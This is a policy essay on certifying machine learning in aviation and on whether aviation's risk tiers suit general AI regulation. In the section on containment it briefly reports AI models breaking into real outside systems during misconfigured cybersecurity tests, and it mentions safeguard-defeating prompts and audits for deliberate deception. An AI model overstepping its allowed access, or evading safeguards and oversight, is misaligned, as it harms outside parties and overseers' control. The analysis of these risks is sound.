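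Redundancy helps only if the units make different mistakes. Suppose each of three units misjudges the aircraft's position in one landing in a thousand. If the errors are independent, all three are wrong together in one landing in a billion. But if just 1 percent of each unit's errors come from a cause that affects all three, such as glare on a wet runway, they are wrong together about once in 100,000 landings. If they agree on the wrong position, no alarm sounds. Paul and colleagues present redundancy as a simple example and leave larger questions open, including how to assign a failure probability to a model and how to test whether a dataset represents the conditions an aircraft will meet.

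Another approach is mathematical proof, which Katz and colleagues used to show that a neural network for a collision-avoidance system had specific safety properties. However, *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the limit of such methods at a few thousand neurons, far fewer than modern image networks have. An FAA report from June 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, concludes that safety-critical uses still need significant advances in assurance and certification.

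Companies are already designing around the lack of standards for certifying AI. Reliable Robotics is automating the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, from taxi to landing, but it uses only conventional algorithms for flight-critical functions. One of its vice presidents called certifying AI "basically a non-starter" for a start-up because there are no standards to follow, according to Aerospace America's *AI Assurance and the Future of Aviation Operations*. Joby Aviation, which makes air taxis, told Evans's panel that its autonomy system uses machine learning for three perception tasks, for which conventional methods work less well: navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness.

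### Europe's rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) took the opposite order. The FAA began with individual projects and plans to generalise from them, while EASA began with general guidance. It also added a second scale, based on how much the system does without a person:

- Level 1 covers systems that assist people.
- Level 2 covers systems that work together with people.
- Level 3 covers advanced automation.

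EASA's scale is independent of design assurance levels. For example, a display that marks the runway for a pilot in fog would be Level 1 because it only assists, but a false marking could be hazardous. The FAA's roadmap has no equivalent scale and leaves the pilot's role to existing rules on automation. A pilot who can overrule a system is one of the main defences against its errors, and EASA's scale is useful because it shows when that defence is gone.

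EASA was more explicit than the FAA about criticality. It said that it would not at first accept machine learning in items at assurance level A or B, and that it would accept only models trained offline on labelled examples. It also gave applicants detailed objectives for what it calls learning assurance. Applicants must document where their data came from, test the model on independent data, and put a numerical bound on how much worse it might perform on new inputs.

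In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed regulations on AI, as Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. They set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist or cooperate with people (Levels 1 and 2). Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will adapt the standards to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA extended its technical guidance to Level 3, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules). The extension covers more techniques and greater autonomy, but it doesn't in itself lift the exclusion of levels A and B, which concerns the severity of failure.

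### A joint standard, and a dispute about evidence

Airlines fly the same aircraft on both sides of the Atlantic, so manufacturers want both regulators to accept one method for certifying machine learning. Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, have been developing one through a joint committee since 2019. Their document, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, covers aircraft and air traffic management. It adds a development process for the machine learning model between the existing standards for systems and those for software and hardware.

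The first edition of ARP6983 / ED-324 will cover only fixed models trained on labelled examples, up to level C. If the safety assessment assigns a higher level, developers cannot use the standard. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), explain this as a guard against "novelty uncertainties". They also report about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a publication target of June 2026. The committee missed that date, and EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. A separate analysis of reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

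The FAA has a more basic objection. It says the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. In meetings with industry, the agency has asked for measurable requirements in six areas:

- how closely the model's outputs match the expected ones
- how it behaves inside and outside its intended conditions
- its expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
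- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

For conventional software, aviation relies on a disciplined development process, but for a trained model the FAA now wants measurements of the product itself. Measuring makes sense because developers can run a model on thousands of examples and count its errors, and because a careful process can still produce a poor model. But the measurements are of little use unless the process was sound. If test images also appear in the training data, the model will score well on them and may do badly elsewhere. Paul and colleagues therefore insist on keeping the training and test data separate. Only records of the process can show that developers did this, so the FAA will need those records as well as the measurements.

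### Should equal risk mean equal requirements?

Manufacturers want regulators to ignore the choice of technology. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* states that AI should not face higher safety requirements than a conventional system with the same risk profile. The association, which represents US aerospace companies, also wants regulators to start with lower-risk uses, judge the whole system instead of the model, and write new rules only where they find gaps. Ford made the same case to Evans's panel, arguing that pilots care whether a function works and whether it warns them when it fails, not how engineers built it.

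The argument is strong as it applies to the safety target. A fatal error is just as bad for passengers when it comes from conventional code. If regulators made AI meet a stricter target, companies would keep older technology even where a neural network was safer, the effect shown by the total-risk curve. A stricter target could also hold machines to a standard that nobody applies to people. Anna Dietrich, a standards consultant on the panel that Aerospace America covered, said the industry has no agreed figure for the reliability it expects of the humans in these systems.

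The phrase "same risk profile" assumes that someone has already established the risk, which is hard to do for a neural network. A failure may be as severe as in conventional software, but its likelihood is less certain because several of the usual checks reveal nothing about a network. A regulator therefore needs additional evidence to be as confident in the network as in conventional software.

Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, propose a method for level D systems that rates the complexity of the model separately from the severity of failure and the degree of autonomy. A simple regression, whose few coefficients an engineer can read, needs minimal validation, while a neural network needs the most, even at level D. They tried the method on a network that identifies military and civilian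 vehicles from the air. Its accuracy met the requirements, but the network had weaknesses that code coverage would have missed. Performance fell with image noise and changing conditions, and monitoring later found vehicles that were not represented in the training data.

The FAA is also more cautious in practice than the association would like. Its roadmap planned a policy under which the agency would take a direct part in AI projects because they are novel, whatever their assurance level. That is reasonable for the first few projects, but scrutiny based on novelty should decline as the agency gains experience. Large networks will remain difficult to inspect for longer. Extra evidence is justified where it replaces a check that no longer works, which depends on the model. It isn't needed for a fitted equation if an engineer can read every coefficient, even if the manufacturer calls the equation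 AI.

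## Does the argument carry over to AI in general?

Almost nobody outside aviation mentions the safety continuum when writing about AI. The phrase appears in the FAA's AI roadmap and in trade coverage of it, such as Unmanned Airspace's, but both concern AI in aircraft. Many writers on AI in general cite aviation as a model, but most point to its safety record or borrow a single practice.

### Who draws on aviation

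The closest match is the Safe AI for Humanity Foundation's *Mandatory Safety Thresholds for AI Deployment* (2026), a working paper from a little-known organisation. One feature it picks out in FAA certification is that different classes of aircraft face different requirements. It proposes three tiers for AI:

- Every general-purpose system would need a published description, a set of safety tests and a legally responsible owner.
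- The most capable systems would also need an independent evaluation.
- Systems that could help cause mass casualties would need government approval before release.

The paper gives no values for the thresholds between tiers. *AI-DAL* (2024) adapts design assurance levels to the security of AI systems in service, but casts doubt on whether full safety-critical standards are realistic for all AI.

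Others take one part of aviation's system. Levy and Perl, in *Bounding the Black Box*, want regulators to set a maximum failure probability for AI, as they do for aircraft. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, applies aviation's rules on evidence to the documents that govern AI systems, such as the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot.

A larger group refers to aviation loosely. Ouyang, in *Stratospheric safety standards*, describes researchers who want medicine to copy aviation's training, its partial immunity for people who report mistakes, and its independent accident investigators. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, look to aviation's voluntary safety bodies. None of these ideas depends on grading aircraft by risk.

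The safety record that attracts these writers also belongs to only one part of aviation. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) praise only scheduled commercial flights in developed countries, and note that other kinds of flying tend to have much weaker records. Anyone who copies the continuum for AI would also copy its lower tiers, where regulators accept more accidents in exchange for cheaper approval.

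None of these works sets out the whole argument for assuring AI in general as the FAA assures aircraft. It needs five premises:

1. Regulators can rank the risk of an AI system before people use it.
2. Failures in the low tiers do little harm.
3. Experience in the low tiers helps regulators judge systems in the higher ones.
4. Regulators can express acceptable risk as a number.
5. A competent body checks both the ranking and the proof.

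### Can regulators rank the risk beforehand?

An aeroplane's seat count is easy to check and stays the same unless someone rebuilds the cabin. A general-purpose model has no comparable feature, because the same model can draft a birthday message and write control software for a water pump.

The EU AI Act, as Levy and Perl summarise it, ranks most systems by use. It bans some practices, imposes strict duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and law enforcement, requires transparency for a third group, and leaves the rest largely unregulated. This approach resembles an aircraft safety assessment, in which severity depends on what a system is for, and it suits a product with one declared purpose. For general-purpose models, the Act adds stricter duties when training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, exceeds 10²⁵ operations.

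Compute is easy to measure, but like weight in the old Part 23, it becomes a poorer guide to risk as technology improves. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a developer could match the ability of a model at the threshold with an eighth of the compute (1.25 × 10²⁴ operations) and avoid the stricter duties.

Developers instead rank models by capability. Every major AI company publishes a framework naming the capabilities that would stop a launch, according to *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026). *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked in September 2026 for mandatory rules on the same basis. Capability indicates danger more directly than compute does, but developers can measure it only after training,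 and a test that fails to bring out an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. Test results can also be unstable. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes in wording made leading models switch between refusing and answering harmful requests in 5 to 20 percent of cases.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a ranking can fail even when the software has a single declared purpose. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too high. After two crashes killed 346 people, the FAA (2022) reviewed the aircraft and listed safety issues including the system's reliance on a single sensor, its ability to reset and repeat its command, and its authority over the aircraft's trim.

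The hazard assessment had underestimated the danger because it assumed that pilots would recognize a malfunction and respond correctly. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that the pilots in the accidents did not respond as assumed. It was also concerned about how several simultaneous alerts affect pilots' performance. Michael Stumo, a bereaved father, told the Senate in *Statement of Michael Stumo* (2020) that Boeing greatly strengthened MCAS during development in 2016 without telling the FAA. He said the agency's acting head later admitted that neither Boeing nor the FAA had designated the system safety-critical.

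A wrong ranking does more damage in a tiered system than in a uniform one, because a product whose risk is underrated skips checks that might have exposed the error. Companies also often make an assumption about AI much like the one about pilots, treating a use as low-risk because a person approves each output. But Levy and Perl cite evidence that people who oversee fast automated systems tend to defer to them.

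Defenders of tiers can reply that regulators should rank each use of a model separately. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach, with the FAA as its case study. Corrigan and colleagues want existing agencies to regulate AI in their own sectors, where they already know the hazards, but concede that some chatbots may not fall under any agency. Ranking by use works for a model that sets drug doses in a hospital. For a general-purpose model, regulators would also need to rank the model by capability and apply the stricter of the two rankings. They would have to rank the model again whenever its developer made it more powerful. No such reassessment happened when Boeing made MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, more powerful.

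### Do low tiers contain the harm?

In aviation, the limits on low tiers are largely physical. A small drone carries little energy, and an experimental aircraft may fly only where its certificate allows. These limits protect the public even if the design is poor, but they become weaker as the equipment becomes more complex. ASTM's *New Practice for Proportional Application of Development Assurance on Aircraft*, a project to define the problem, reports that advanced technologies are entering lower-level aircraft that are exempt from development assurance.

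An AI model can affect outside systems even from a test environment, which should be its most contained setting because it has no customers. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. That month, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) cited such incidents in a letter to Senate leaders and called for more examination of models before companies deploy them, even internally (ARI, 2026).

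Even if this was an ordinary engineering mistake, and developers can keep test computers off the internet just as the FAA keeps experimental aircraft away from crowds, the barrier is itself a safety system. Developers should build and check it to a standard that matches the worst the model could do outside, however harmless the test is meant to be.

The number of copies is a separate problem. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in ten million. The risk to each user is small, but a billion conversations a day would produce 100 such cases. Aviation already allows for this to some extent, because ASTM's definition of "extremely improbable" covers the whole operating life of all aircraft of one type. The two 737 MAX crashes, less than five months apart, also involved a flaw shared by a fleet.

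AI differs from aviation in scale and in how suddenly a flaw can spread. Aircraft sensors usually fail one at a time, whereas someone who finds a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards can publish it, and others can use it on every copy the same day. A developer can also quickly correct every copy it runs on its own computers, which no airline can do with a fleet, but it cannot correct copies that people have downloaded. An AI system's tier should therefore depend on how many people use it and whether the developer can withdraw it, as well as on how much harm a single error could do.

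### When does experience carry over?

Machine learning in aircraft has made some progress up the scale. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that researchers have shown it to be compatible with conventional assurance up to level C in selected applications, including runway sign recognition. It also cites a review that concluded no single certification method is sufficient at all levels of criticality. The step from level D to level C kept the same kind of task and evidence, so experience could carry over.

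More capable AI models may behave in ways that earlier ones could not. The chance that a model causes a particular harm can be written as *p = c × a × s*. The term *c* is the chance that the model is able to cause the harm, *a* is the chance that a model able to cause it tries to, whether or not a user asks, and *s* is the chance that the safeguards then fail. If a small model cannot find security flaws, *c* is zero and so is *p*, whatever *a* and *s* are. A million uses of that model without a cyberattack would give no evidence of how a model that can find such flaws would behave, or whether the safeguards would stop it.

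Experience with weaker models is still useful for studying problems that stronger ones share, such as users trusting answers too readily or monitoring that misses known kinds of misuse. For a new capability, developers learn more by giving a few people access to the new model. According to Gadinis, Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it judged its most capable model too dangerous for general release and limited it to a small group of cybersecurity partners. It widened access after the federal government agreed. This limited release resembles an experimental certificate for an aircraft. However, trusted partners have little reason to misuse a model, so their use of it is weak evidence of what strangers will do with it.

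Aviation also has a rule for when old evidence no longer counts. Under DO-330, the standard for software tools used in certification, a developer who changes a tool must requalify it and analyse which earlier evidence still holds. If only the operating environment changes, the developer must show that the new one is equivalent. Zietsman would apply this principle to governing documents, because he thinks aviation's rules don't work for AI systems whose outputs vary. But developers can bear the burden of proof even when outputs are unpredictable. When a new model appears, regulators could disregard the old model's safety evidence unless the developer shows that it applies to the new one.

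### Can acceptable risk have a number?

Levy and Perl propose that a public authority choose a maximum failure probability and define the conditions in which it applies. The developer would then test the model on many slightly altered inputs and calculate an upper bound on its failure rate. The model would pass if that bound was no higher than the authority's maximum. The procedure needs no access to the model's internals, and the authority would have to state publicly how much risk it accepts.

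They illustrate it with automatic emergency braking in a car, using the airliner figure of one failure in a billion hours. They calculate the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average from a sample can differ from the true average. For a maximum failure rate δ and a permitted chance α of wrongly passing the model, even a perfect score requires *n* = ln(1/α) ÷ 2δ² test images. With δ at 10⁻⁹ and α at 1 percent, that is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, or some 73,000 years of testing at a million images a second. A simpler test that counts failures would need about 4.6 billion independent images if it found none. Both figures treat the hourly limit as a limit per image, but a camera takes many images in an hour, so the limit per image would have to be far stricter.

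The method also covers only random variation within the chosen conditions. It excludes deliberate attacks, although misuse is one of the main risks of general-purpose models. An attacker who knows which input causes a failure can trigger it every time, even if it occurs for only one in a million random inputs.

A regulator would still have to choose the number. The FAA worked backwards from the fatal accident rate of existing light aeroplanes. Where AI takes over a routine task, a regulator could start from the record of the people who did it before. Ouyang cites a World Health Organization estimate that one in ten hospital patients in high-income countries is harmed by an adverse event. A regulator could find the share that comes from dosing errors and require an AI dosing system to do better.

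No such record exists for catastrophes that have never happened, such as a pandemic started with AI's help. Incident reports may fill some of the gap for lesser harms. Gadinis notes that since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to report serious incidents within 15 days. To calculate an incident rate from these reports, a regulator would also need a measure of how much people use each model, like flight hours in aviation.

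The best defence of tiers is that they don't need this premise. For software, aviation uses design assurance levels instead of failure probabilities. A one-in-a-billion limit for a neural network would borrow a figure that engineers apply to whole aircraft functions and physical parts. *Safety Cases* (2024) suggests that regulators judge AI with the International Civil Aviation Organization's risk matrix, which sorts hazards into broad levels of likelihood and severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that aviation combines probabilities with fixed requirements. Part 23, for example, requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and AI regulators could similarly require that the failure of one safeguard never be enough to cause one.

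### Who checks the ranking and the proof?

The FAA cannot examine every part of every design, so it authorises some manufacturers' employees to approve work on its behalf. According to Brundage and colleagues, by the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing was certifying 96 percent of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39 percent of the employees with this authority reported undue pressure from management, and 29 percent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

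The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. Congress limited delegation and strengthened whistleblower protections in 2020. Even so, in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the inspector general doubted that the FAA could reliably spot future high-risk problems among Boeing's delegated staff.

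In July 2026, the Trump administration was reviewing a plan for a different arrangement, an AI regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). FINRA is a private body that brokerage firms fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had just published a similar proposal. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for release in the United States.

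The administration had not decided what tests its version would require or who would pay for them. In July the new body was to report to the SEC, but by September Gadinis described it as reporting to a Treasury official. President Trump wrote that month that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

An industry-funded watchdog would improve on the FAA's arrangement because its examiners would not work for the company they were examining, but it would still depend on the industry for money. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares this dependence to that of the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the firms whose securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends that companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for the standards. The Federation of American Scientists' *We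 Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal clearinghouse assign auditors so that developers cannot choose their own.

Critics disagree about who should set the standards. ARI and its allies want the government to set binding standards. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, would allow self-regulatory bodies only a narrow role. Gadinis distrusts a federal regulator because a Supreme Court decision in June 2026 left almost every agency answerable to the president. He prefers an independent standards board and professional auditors, as in accounting.

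Aviation's experience suggests that who drafts a standard matters less than whether a public body can reject it, as the FAA did with parts of nine ASTM standards. A regulator needs expertise to use that power well. Corrigan and colleagues describe a shortage of AI specialists across the federal government, and the Council on Foreign Relations says that companies now decide how much access outside evaluators get.

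Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can provide. Stricter levels would apply where errors would be more serious.

| Level | Length of audit | What it could detect | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Obvious dangerous capabilities and basic safety failures | Available |
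| AAL-2 | Months | Careless practice and selective reporting of results | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Most concealment | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception | Possibly late 2027 |

They put the cost at roughly $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1 and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. The largest developers could spread that over many users, so cost is a weak reason to exempt them. The strictest audits may not be possible yet, which is a harder problem. When nobody can supply the proof an aircraft system needs, the regulator keeps the system out of service, as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has done with machine learning at levels A and B. Tiers for AI would offer the same protection only if the regulator could block a release until the required audit existed.
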